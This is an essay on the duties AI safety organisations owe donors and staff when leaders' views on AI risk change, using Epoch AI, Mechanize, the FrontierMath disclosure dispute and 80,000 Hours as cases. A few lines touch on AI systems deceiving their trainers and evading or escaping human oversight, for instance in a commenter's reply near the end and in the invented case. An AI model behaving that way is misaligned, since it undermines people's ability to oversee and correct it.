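# What AI safety organisations owe staff and funders when views on AI risk change

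## What kinds of organisation and what kinds of change of mind are in question?

An AI safety organisation is one founded, or mainly funded, to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The most extreme such harm is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most of these organisations are charities funded by grants, and a few are companies. Many of their staff joined, and many of their donors gave, because they shared a worry about where AI was heading. Some of those people later come to worry less, which raises the questions of what the organisation owes to everyone who relied on its earlier outlook and what a funder could fairly have asked for at the start. The issue drew wide attention in 2025, when three researchers left the nonprofit Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Fortune called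 the move a dramatic shift.

### The organisations

Research and forecasting nonprofits collect evidence about AI and publish estimates of how it will develop. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, keeps data on AI models and hardware and writes benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do. People disagree about whether it is an AI safety organisation. Its launch announcement, *Announcing Epoch*, described a group that would support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on society as large as those of the industrial revolution. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that the staff disagree over whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on the question. Some donors could have read the launch announcement as a plan for safety work, and others as a plan to collect and publish statistics.

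Evaluators examine AI systems for dangerous abilities and check the precautions of the companies that build them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. People have little reason to trust an evaluator's verdict if the company being evaluated paid for it, so METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models.

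Training programmes bring people into the field. MATS runs a ten-week fellowship in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), security and governance. Its call for applicants, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026), offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and a mentor from a laboratory or a research group. MATS reports in *Applying to MATS* that it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Such a programme has little control over fellows after they leave, and if one later changes their mind, they will probably be working for another organisation by then.

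Some AI companies also have a safety purpose in their founding documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But much of the company's work is capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more able rather than safer or better understood, and critics therefore don't consider it a safety organisation. Disputes about whether an organisation has kept to its purpose apply fully to Anthropic, but disputes about donated money hardly do, because it raises money from investors.

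### Who pays

The charities depend heavily on one grantmaker. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the roughly $566 million listed for all funders. The expected share for 2026 is lower, about 54% of $1.85 billion, largely because the OpenAI Foundation and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy expect to give much more. These totals are rough because some money is listed twice and many entries are estimates. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers a narrower set of grants and also shows giving rising, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on course for 2026.

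A single recipient can depend more heavily on one source of money than the field as a whole does. MATS's *Financial Transparency* itemises about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, some 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Other funders sometimes draw on the same fortune. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, long the vehicle of the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended in its main 2026 round. Coefficient has begun to direct other people's money too. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts the amount at over $200 million in 2025, but that figure covers all its causes, including global health and farm animals.

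An employee who has grown less worried about AI has a reason to keep quiet about it if their organisation has a funder it could not replace. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that concentration of funding should be judged by whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if that funder withdrew, and that often nobody could. He reports being in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Lewars acknowledges that he stands to gain if funding spreads out, because he runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a fund, but the incentive he describes is still plausible.

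At least one grantee, however, did not need a uniformly worried staff to keep its largest funder. In 2026, a year after Epoch had publicly declared itself neutral on whether AI progress is good, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended a renewal of $68 million over three years, and Coefficient's announcement described Epoch as a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI. Funders' views also change. In the same announcement, the head of Coefficient's grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity reports expecting transformative AI sooner than before. A funder and a grantee can therefore come to disagree even if nobody at the grantee has changed their mind since the grant.

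### Beliefs, values and strategy

"They stopped caring about AI risk" can describe several different changes. The simplest is a change in belief. Someone who once thought AI systems were likely to take control away from humans now thinks it unlikely, perhaps because current models behave better than they had feared, or because an argument that once convinced them no longer does. New evidence can reverse this kind of change, and colleagues who disagree know what to argue about.

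A person's values can change while their beliefs stay the same. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the chance that it kills everyone from 10% to 9%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation. But about 60 million people die each year from other causes, or 600 million over the decade. If earlier AI would have saved even a fifth of them, the delay would lead to 120 million deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore reject the delay, while someone who also counts everyone who might be born in later centuries should accept it, because extinction would prevent all of those lives too. They can disagree about the delay even if they agree on every number. So if a director comes to put more weight on people alive today, a donor who gave for the sake of future generations can't win the director back with another forecast.

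A change of strategy alters the means but leaves the fear and the values in place. Someone who wanted AI development to slow down may decide that faster progress is safer, for instance because it keeps careful developers ahead of careless ones. Anthropic's founders held a related view early on. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and sales. This kind of change is the hardest for an outsider to assess, because one would expect capabilities work both from a person pursuing the old goal by a new route and from a person who has dropped it.

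In practice the three overlap. After Mechanize turned to automating software engineering, Leong called the choice irresponsible on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and reasoning. A reply in his thread started from the view that a "software singularity", in which AI improves its own software in a runaway loop, is unlikely. If that is right, automating software engineering won't bring extremely large gains, and the strategy looks much less reckless. The disagreement was therefore in good part about a forecast, although it sounded like one about responsibility.

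All of these are changes in people, and an organisation's work need not change with them. Mission drift is the movement of an organisation's actual work away from its stated purpose, whether or not anyone decided on it. A director can stop fearing AI while the organisation goes on publishing the same careful data, and a nonprofit whose staff are as worried as ever can gradually end up doing whatever paying clients want. Sevilla lists the questions that Epoch asks before it takes on a paying partner, starting with whether the project will deepen its understanding of AI. Those questions guard against drift regardless of what the staff believe about risk.

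### Why people change their minds

One commenter on the Epoch dispute distinguished three explanations for why people might take up work that their critics think harmful. They may know that it is bad for the world and do it anyway because it is good for them. They may sincerely think it harmless, but only because self-interest has biased their judgement, which is known as motivated reasoning. Or they may think it harmless and have reached that view in a way that gives no cause for suspicion. The commenter added that, for someone who judges acts only by their consequences, these differences don't matter in themselves, because the work does the same good or harm in each case. They do matter for what other people should do next.

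Argument is useless against someone who knowingly acts out of self-interest, because that person already agrees with the critics. All colleagues and funders can do is protect themselves, by withdrawing their trust and access to money or confidential work. If the person also misled a donor about their intentions, they are responsible for the deception as well as the harm.

Bent judgement is harder to establish than lying and needs gentler handling, because an accusation of bad faith would be false and insulting. It helps to disclose financial interests, have people with nothing to gain review the judgement, and record beforehand what evidence would change one's mind. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI laboratories for staff, so many people in the field have an attractive offer within reach if they can feel comfortable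 taking it. But there is also pressure to stay worried, since a safety researcher's salary, friends and reputation may all depend on AI remaining dangerous. A critic who suspects motive only in those who become less worried overlooks this pressure.

Someone whose view changes through honest reasoning should be candid about it, and others should respond by arguing about the substance rather than punishing them. An organisation that penalises honest changes of mind will soon stop hearing about them, which is a problem if its job is to find out how dangerous AI is. But people who honestly change their minds are still bound by their earlier commitments, just as someone who borrowed a car for one journey has to ask the owner before taking a different one, even if they sincerely think it would be better.

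Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation is true, and the person concerned may not know either. People also have mixed motives. A rule that depends on correctly judging a colleague's sincerity will often fail, and when it does, it will favour whoever tells the better story. It is much easier to check what people said to one another at the time of a gift or job offer.

### Promises, understandings and hopes

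A promise is an explicit assurance that another party may rely on. METR's statement that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies is close to a promise, because it sets a rule for future conduct. Barnes's remark that METR has "to date" taken no payment from the laboratories for running evaluations describes past conduct and does not commit METR to anything. A donor could easily get the same impression from both statements.

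An implied understanding arises without any such assurance, when one side's words and conduct give the other good reason to expect something and the first side knows it. A fair test is whether both sides, if asked on the day of the gift, would have called the point too obvious to need stating. When Epoch was raising money, it wrote in the *Epoch Impact Report 2022* that it wanted to enable better governance of the economic transition that AI would bring, by gathering information about it. A donor who gave because of that passage can reasonably claim an understanding that Epoch's work would continue to inform governance. The passage gives much weaker support to a claim that Epoch's staff would stay afraid of AI, or would never leave to build it, because the stated aim concerns information, not staff opinions.

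One party can hope for something the other never agreed to. A donor to MATS may hope that every fellow will spend a career on safety, and the alumni figures make that hope sensible, but a fellow does not agree to such a career by accepting a stipend for ten weeks of research.

The strength of anyone's complaint depends on these differences. Someone who breaks a promise wrongs the person who received it, even if the change of mind was honest. When an understanding lapses, the people still relying on it are owed at least enough notice to adjust. A donor who had only hoped for something has a good reason to give elsewhere next year. The same distinctions apply to staff. A researcher who turned down a laboratory to join a nonprofit has relied on its purpose just as donors do, usually with less in writing.

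The law also distinguishes between unrestricted and restricted donations, and courts enforce the distinction. A recipient may spend an unrestricted gift on any of its charitable purposes. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists grants of this kind under "General Support", including all $13.2 million it shows from Open Philanthropy between June 2022 and April 2024. A restricted gift may legally be spent only on a stated purpose. The $200,000 that Epoch lists from Leopold Aschenbrenner for a benchmark pilot would be restricted if its terms bound Epoch to that use. Unless the Open Philanthropy grant agreements added conditions, a complaint that Epoch spent that money after its outlook had changed would have to rest on an informal understanding rather than a legal restriction.

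## What happened when three Epoch AI researchers left to found Mechanize?

Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and five others founded Epoch AI in April 2022. Three years later Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize. Much of the argument that followed was about Epoch's purpose, so this section starts with what its founders said while raising money.

### Epoch's purpose and its early money

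*Announcing Epoch*, which Sevilla posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 June 2022, described a research group that would work closely with Open Philanthropy and the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Epoch, of $1.96 million, that month. It filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so it evidently expected Epoch's work to help with those risks. But the public description of the grant, in Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, mentions only the research.

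By February 2023 Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time jobs, and was seeking more money. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* asked for $6.07 million over two years, with $2.64 million for the year to September 2024 and $3.42 million for the year to September 2025. A commenter in the later dispute described this appeal accurately and worried that Epoch might have raised money under one outlook and spent it under another, which could give donors a case for a refund. Two months after the appeal, Open Philanthropy gave $6.9 million, more than Epoch had requested. If Epoch kept to its budget, it was still spending that money when Mechanize launched, but it hasn't published the cash-flow figures that would confirm this.

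Epoch AI lists the following grants from Open Philanthropy and, after the renaming, Coefficient Giving:

| Date on Epoch's list | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
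| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Another commenter put Open Philanthropy's support for Epoch at $9 million. That is right for the grants up to April 2023, which add up to $9.07 million, but by the end of March 2025 the total was about $13.3 million. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the two-year, $4.1 million grant to February 2025, which conflicts with the April 2024 date given elsewhere. The $8.5 million grant came in the same month as the Mechanize announcement, but Epoch doesn't give the day, so it's unclear whether the grantmaker had heard the news when it decided.

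Donors other than Open Philanthropy also had an interest in the matter. In January 2025, three months before the launch, Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 and Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000, both for general support. Carl Shulman had given $100,000 in March 2023.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch had lost some people's trust before the launch, in a dispute over FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult maths problems. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, and press coverage explained that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI was paying for the work. It first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a model called o3 and claimed the model had solved about 25% of the problems. Even then, Epoch did not say that OpenAI had most of the answers.

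In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch, writing as Meemi on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that many of the people building the benchmark hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, then alleged that six contributing mathematicians had told her the same. According to AI News, she also claimed they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known of OpenAI's privileged access. Her account is second-hand, but Epoch did not dispute the basic complaint.

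Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. According to Fortune (2025), he said that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. He also wrote that Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but had not done so systematically and had not named the laboratory. He thought Epoch should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal.

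Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the problems and solutions, except for an unfinished set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

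This account weakens part of Besiroglu's explanation. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but the agreement had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore doesn't explain why so many of them knew nothing about the sponsor. Some commenters suspected that Epoch kept quiet because mathematicians would have refused the work. Another suggested that the staff who recruited mathematicians may not have been in the meetings with OpenAI. Public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

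Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the FrontierMath problems, and several commenters asked why Epoch had not got this in writing. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. He also said it had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and nobody has produced evidence against either claim.

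Critics who worried about AI risk had a further objection, which would stand even if OpenAI never trained on the problems. A company that holds the answers can test many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, which is much more useful for research than sending each finished model to Epoch and getting back only a final score. So mathematicians who believed they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous abilities may have helped a leading developer improve its models. One defender of the project replied that telling the world how capable AI has become is probably worth some acceleration. That may be true, but all the contributors should have been able to weigh that trade-off before they agreed to take part, and many were not.

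Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements from the outset. Open Philanthropy still supported the benchmark after the dispute, granting $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists the grant among the organisation's work on AI risk.

### The launch of Mechanize

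Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced Mechanize in mid-April 2025. Their stated aim was "the full automation of the economy". They planned to achieve this by selling simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, which is clearly capabilities work. In a simulated workplace, an AI agent attempts a task from somebody's job, such as repairing a piece of software, and receives a grade. According to a profile of the company on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, the grade acts as a reward signal. The model then becomes more likely to repeat what earned it a high grade, a method known as reinforcement learning.

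The founders predicted that automation would bring explosive growth and much higher living standards. To show the size of the market, they cited the wages paid to workers worldwide, around $60 trillion a year. Barnett described the company as a bet that most of AI's value will come from broad automation rather than from "geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that mainly do research. Epoch's newsletter had published the same argument while the founders worked at Epoch.

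Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil would stay "for another month or so". Epoch reposted the announcement on X and wished the founders luck. The user who posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a tacit endorsement. This is weak evidence of endorsement, because employers often wish departing staff well whatever they think of the new job.

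Some people reacted angrily, including Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, who called Besiroglu a traitor. Others were puzzled by the anger, because the founders had long doubted the usual arguments about AI risk in public, on podcasts and, in Barnett's case, on the forum. One commenter thought that people who had believed Epoch was part of the AI safety community had only themselves to blame. Another replied that Epoch had sought donations on the forum in 2023 and job applicants as recently as December 2024, without any disclaimer, so readers could reasonably have assumed some shared outlook. This is a somewhat persuasive account of how the impression arose, but the second commenter saw no good reason to hold the three founders responsible for Epoch's posts.

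A few people thought the reaction was out of proportion, because start-ups with grand aims usually fail and Mechanize would probably have a negligible effect on AI progress.

### What Sevilla said about his own views

Sevilla, who was staying at Epoch, joined the forum discussion to explain himself. He wrote that he had co-started Epoch to get more evidence on AI and AI risk, and had become "more skeptical of AI Risk" as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but he had changed his mind often and announcing every update took time. He also distinguished his own opinions from Epoch's. He said the staff held a range of views, which he thought helped them work out what would happen. People he disagreed with also relied on Epoch's data, he wrote, for example in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast AI progress.

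He had been more specific on X, where he gave a median estimate of 2045 for the nearly full automation of society, with very large benefits by 2030. He was concerned about the concentration of power and about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their institutions as AI does more of the work, but not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI systems. He doubted that anyone would solve alignment robustly, yet he opposed export controls and on balance supported faster development, so that people could benefit earlier. He put the probability that AI would be net bad for humans at 15%.

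That last figure covers every outcome in which AI does people more harm than good, including many that are much less severe than an existential catastrophe. One of Sevilla's defenders nevertheless cited it as his estimate of existential risk.

He then said he would refuse to delay AI by 100 years even if this cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider it if the delay cut the risk by a factor of 100. The two delays are closer in benefit than they sound, since the first removes 14 percentage points of risk and the second 14.85. He was probably expressing a strong reluctance to wait a century rather than an exact trade-off, and he said he didn't think anyone faced this choice.

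People were most upset by his remark that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI. He explained that for some of his older relatives, it might matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or in 20. One critic answered that effective altruists are supposed to care about everyone's welfare impartially. Jeff Kaufman replied that he could not recall anyone in the movement asking people to care as much about strangers as about those they love.

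A more careful objection concerned Sevilla's job. A politician may favour her own mother in private life but not when voting on a law, and somebody whose work on AI could expose the public to harm may have a similar duty to be impartial. The comparison only partly fits, because Sevilla cannot make AI arrive sooner for his relatives without making it arrive sooner for everybody. He is therefore favouring people alive now over people who would live later, and to some extent the old over the young, who have more time to wait. Many people who have never mentioned their families hold the same position.

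The timing of these statements matters to earlier donors. Sevilla posted in January 2025 that slowing down AI development was a mistake, but he published the fuller list of his views only after the Mechanize announcement. A commenter who had argued that Epoch's outlook was already public corrected the claim after noticing the date. These statements don't show what Sevilla thought in February 2023, when Epoch was asking for two years of funding.

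### Did existential risk still motivate him?

Two well-known figures in AI safety read Sevilla's statements very differently. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, wrote that Sevilla was sincerely motivated by reducing existential risk, though not only by that. Nanda thought Sevilla differed from others worried about existential risk on empirical questions, such as which risks are likely and when they might arrive.

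Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He believed Sevilla valued his current work mostly for other reasons and would continue it even if it slightly increased existential risk. As evidence, he quoted Sevilla saying he would not endanger his family and the current generation for a small decrease in the chance of AI going extremely badly. Habryka accepted that existential risk could motivate Sevilla in principle, but saw no sign that it was an important influence on what Sevilla or Epoch did. He also thought one should assume a person is not motivated by existential risk unless they directly say they are.

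Several people sided with Nanda in their replies, arguing that a person can value two things and still give up a little of one for a lot of the other. Hardly anyone would give up their life to lower existential risk by one part in a million, but nobody concludes that they don't care about it. One participant checked the original posts and found that the quotations had left out Sevilla's concern about gradual disempowerment, which some people in the field count as an existential risk. Sevilla had also written that it was not his place to make such a decision for everyone by himself.

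Someone else suggested that both sides were looking for a motive that might not exist. Sevilla may believe that people handle important technology better when they understand it, without having worked out what final goal this serves, much as a donor may give cash to very poor families because it seems like a good thing to do.

Sevilla's own words don't quite support either Nanda's or Habryka's account of him. He said that he started Epoch to get evidence about AI risk, and one can investigate whether a danger is real without having decided to fight it. Nanda therefore credited him with an aim that he had not clearly stated. Habryka also went too far in concluding that Sevilla considers existential risk unimportant relative to almost any other issue. Refusing a remedy that requires great sacrifice shows that someone has other priorities, but it doesn't show how highly they would rank the risk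 if the remedy required little sacrifice.

### What nobody has established

No critic has shown that Epoch broke a promise. The commenter who raised the question of refunds said they did not know what Epoch had told its donors. Grant agreements or private conversations may still include unpublished assurances.

It is also unclear whether Mechanize used anything that belonged to Epoch. The forum user who announced the news presumed that the company was using evaluations built at Epoch, and Habryka wondered whether it would have had to pay for them. Neither offered evidence that Mechanize had used them. Epoch publishes most of its research, so former employees can read it like anyone else, but Epoch would have needed OpenAI's written permission to share the FrontierMath questions that OpenAI commissioned. The founders took their ideas about automation with them, but Epoch had already made those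 public.

Besiroglu and Erdil must have done some preparation for Mechanize while they were still on Epoch's staff, because they announced the company before they left. Nobody has shown that they built its products during that time or in hours that Epoch paid for. One commenter, relying on memory of a post on X, claimed that the founders had worked on closely related projects at Epoch. When challenged, the commenter conceded that it would be "a little too strong" to say that the founders had definitely built Mechanize there. The commenter had looked for direct work on automating jobs and found only research into the likely effects of automation.

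The same commenter had given the impression that Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize, when it had funded Epoch. The commenter withdrew the suggestion that Open Philanthropy had knowingly supported the company, but still thought grant money had probably paid for early work through the founders' salaries. That depends on the unproven claim about what they did at Epoch. Welcome to the Jungle lists the company's backers as Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison, Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. It does not list Open Philanthropy. Friedman had also paid for the pilot of FrontierMath, so at least one of Mechanize's investors had supported Besiroglu's earlier work. It is ordinary for founders to find investors this way, and it doesn't show that anything improper happened.

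### Both organisations since then

Mechanize started with software development. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* described a plan to replace human computer work entirely, and quoted Besiroglu describing the goal as to "fully automate work". Mechanize still had this aim in February 2026, when its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer* (2026) repeated the phrase about automating the economy and said the company sold its training environments to the leading AI laboratories.

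Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a company-tracking page, reports that Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a $500 million valuation and had between 30 and 50 employees. If so, the investors bought less than 2% of the company. Those who expected Mechanize to come to nothing were probably too dismissive, given who its customers are, though a high valuation doesn't prove that it has sped up AI progress.

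The founders have also answered their critics at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will acquire aims alien to human ones and, once powerful enough, kill everybody. The founders object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no prediction about present-day systems that could prove them wrong. They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. They argue that evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which hold little information, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so developers should get something much closer to what they train for. They also expect AI to pass through many intermediate levels of power, which would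 give developers time to notice and correct faults.

A commenter replied that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving one's trainers, may not appear until a system is capable of it, so its absence today isn't very reassuring. The essay also has another weakness, which is that it argues against the view that catastrophe is nearly certain. Someone who thought the chance was 10% could accept most of it and still want Mechanize to stop. The essay does suggest that the founders have reasons for thinking their work is safe, whether or not those reasons are good enough.

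Epoch still describes its mission as building a shared understanding of AI. It says on its funding page that it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it acknowledges that some of its projects speed up AI development. It has continued to work with AI companies, and its listed partners for 2026 include Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for which it audited the FrontierMath data, as well as the European Union's AI Office. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that it will have more money to spend if AI becomes very important. These investments give Epoch, which is officially neutral, a modest financial interest in the industry's success.

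Epoch's clearest policy change since early 2025 is its commitment to disclose any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. Before taking on a partner, it also asks whether it will have full editorial independence. These policies address the complaints about FrontierMath but don't cover what staff may do when they leave.

Epoch lists $47.8 million from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, and more than half of it, $26.1 million, came in 2026. The October payment of $22.7 million is almost exactly a third of the $68 million renewal, so it is probably the first of three annual instalments.

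## What does an organisation owe donors once their views diverge?

An organisation's statements to donors can be true when it raises their money but out of date when it spends it. Jason, the commenter who raised the question of refunds in the Epoch dispute, argued that Epoch was plausibly still spending safety-minded donors' gifts from its 2023 appeal after its outlook had shifted. He asked whether those donors would have funded such a long runway, meaning the time an organisation can operate on the money it already holds, if they had known about the shift in advance. If not, Epoch might have an ethical duty to refund the unspent money or regrant it to another organisation that serves the donors' purpose.

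This argument applies even if nobody lied. Jason's clearest example was a progressive campaign group that sincerely decides to become more moderate. It generally shouldn't use money donated by progressives to promote its new position.

But if the only test is what donors would have done, too many complaints would count. A donor might not have given if she had known that the director would move the office or vote for a party she dislikes. An organisation is answerable only for changes it had reason to think would matter to her as a donor. Many donors would also have only a partial claim. Someone who would have funded the organisation for a year, but not for 30 months, can complain only about the money meant for the last 18 months.

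Donors who fund research on AI risk also know that the researchers may end up less worried, and they should accept that result. A town that pays engineers to inspect a bridge can't demand its money back because they find the bridge sound. But donors could fairly object if the researchers, once reassured, spent the rest of the money on making AI more powerful.

### What the donors got

Jason acknowledged that Epoch's donors had arguably received the forecasts and data they paid for. That is a good answer for money Epoch had already spent, but it applies to unspent money only if the organisation plans to keep producing the same kind of research.

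Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, seems content. It renewed its support after Sevilla had set out his views, so it would probably have given Epoch long-term funding in 2023 even if it had foreseen them. We can infer little from this about smaller donors, some of whom may have given because they wanted AI development to slow down.

Jason also thought that any shift at Epoch was less pronounced than the campaign group's. How large a shift seems depends on what the donor was paying for. The campaign group produces a political position, so when that position changes, the donor no longer gets what they paid for. A table of computing costs is equally useful whether or not the person who compiled it fears AI. But a donor who had hoped that Epoch's director would urge caution on officials could reasonably consider Epoch's shift very large.

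Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, should refund its donors too. In March 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping the world handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It kept its older articles online and still listed jobs in other fields, though it set a higher bar for including them. But it planned no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and little or no research into other careers. This changed the charity's work much more than Sevilla's opinions changed Epoch's. A donor who gave in 2024 because of its advice on factory farming, for example, would get much less of the work they had meant to fund.

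80,000 Hours had a fair defence. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and it said its goal was still to do the most good through people's careers. Its later review described the change as "focusing harder" on AGI (80,000 Hours, 2025). Critics complained that comparing causes had been its core work and that it was now treating the comparison as finished. Koehler replied that organisations have always needed some intermediate outcome to aim at in order to do good. That is true, but a charity with such a broad goal could defend almost any change of direction this way.

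Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, evidently accepted the move. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists it as having given over £20 million in total, with donations in both 2025 and 2026. The largest donor's consent doesn't cover the smaller ones, so Jason's argument does apply to 80,000 Hours, at least for people who gave with other causes in mind. Critics of Epoch who find that absurd may object to the direction Epoch took rather than to an organisation changing course on its donors' money.

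Earlier donors to 80,000 Hours also helped to pay for its reputation, which no refund can return, so it was especially important to tell them about the change early. One user wanted the charity to launch its AI work under a separate name and keep the old organisation running, because it had built up trust over thirteen years that newer projects couldn't quickly replace. A staff member answered that a separate website was still possible, but that the charity had to decide how to use its existing resources and wanted its main site to reflect how urgent it thought AI was. Another commenter, untanglerfish, suggested that the charity commit in advance to restoring its broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level. A public commitment like that would at least let donors judge how permanent the change was.

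### Words, reliance and work

There are three plausible tests for whether a change creates a duty to donors. The words test looks at what the organisation told them. The reliance test looks at what they could reasonably count on, given its words, its conduct and what it knew about their reasons for giving. The work test looks only at whether the organisation now does something different. They often give different answers:

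| Case | Words test | Reliance test | Work test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director stops fearing AI but the research continues as before | No duty, unless the appeal cited the director's views | Notice to donors who backed the director's judgement | No duty |
| 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI | Weak claim, since it had ranked AI first for years | Stronger claim for donors who gave with other causes in mind | Strong claim |
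| A group that promised to refuse money from AI companies accepts some, and its research stays the same | Strong claim | Strong claim for donors who knew of the promise | No duty |

The words test is easy to apply, because anyone can reread a funding appeal, and it protects organisations from being held to expectations they never encouraged. But it rewards vagueness, because a charity that promises only to improve the future can switch to almost any work without breaking its promise.

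The work test leaves staff free to think what they like, but it can miss a change made through many small choices. A director who no longer fears AI might drop a study of how AI systems evade oversight and commission one on productivity, then make a few similar choices. Each may be reasonable, and donors could take years to notice the pattern. The test also counts against an organisation that replaces a failing programme with a better one that has the same aim, though most donors would want it to do so.

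The reliance test handles these cases better, though people will argue about when reliance was reasonable. That should depend partly on the donor. One participant in the Epoch thread pointed out that funders who worried about the staff's views could have asked for more information or some kind of guarantee. A foundation with professional grantmakers can fairly be expected to do this, but someone who gives $500 after reading a forum post can't interview the director.

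The hardest case is a director whose beliefs change while the organisation's output stays the same. Donors who give general support are often relying on the director's judgement about which questions to study, whom to hire and how to word an uncertain finding. A change of belief can affect all of these before it shows in the output, so the director should tell donors who relied on that judgement. Repaying them would be excessive while the research they funded continues, because they are still getting most of what they wanted and can decline to give again.

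Reliance is the best guide to whether an organisation owes its donors a duty, and the organisation's words and work are the main evidence of what donors could rely on. The duty should also grow with the size of the change. Donors deserve notice when the leaders' relevant beliefs change, and a say over the remaining money when the leaders want to spend it on something else.

### An invented case

Suppose a research group raises $6 million to study how AI systems might escape human control. The money should last 30 months at $200,000 a month. A foundation gave $4.5 million, an investor gave $1.2 million and several hundred small donors gave $300,000 between them, all without legal restrictions. At month 18, with $2.4 million left, the leaders conclude that loss of control is unlikely, and they want to study AI's effect on economic growth instead.

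Organisations should tell all their donors before they redirect the work. Leaders needn't report every passing doubt, but they should speak up once they could no longer honestly send the original appeal. If they wait until month 24, only $1.2 million will remain, and they will have spent half the money donors could have redirected. They should also ask donors for their views while the decision is still open. A newcomer complained of a lack of transparency and input in the forum post *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, even though 80,000 Hours had published its reasons at length.

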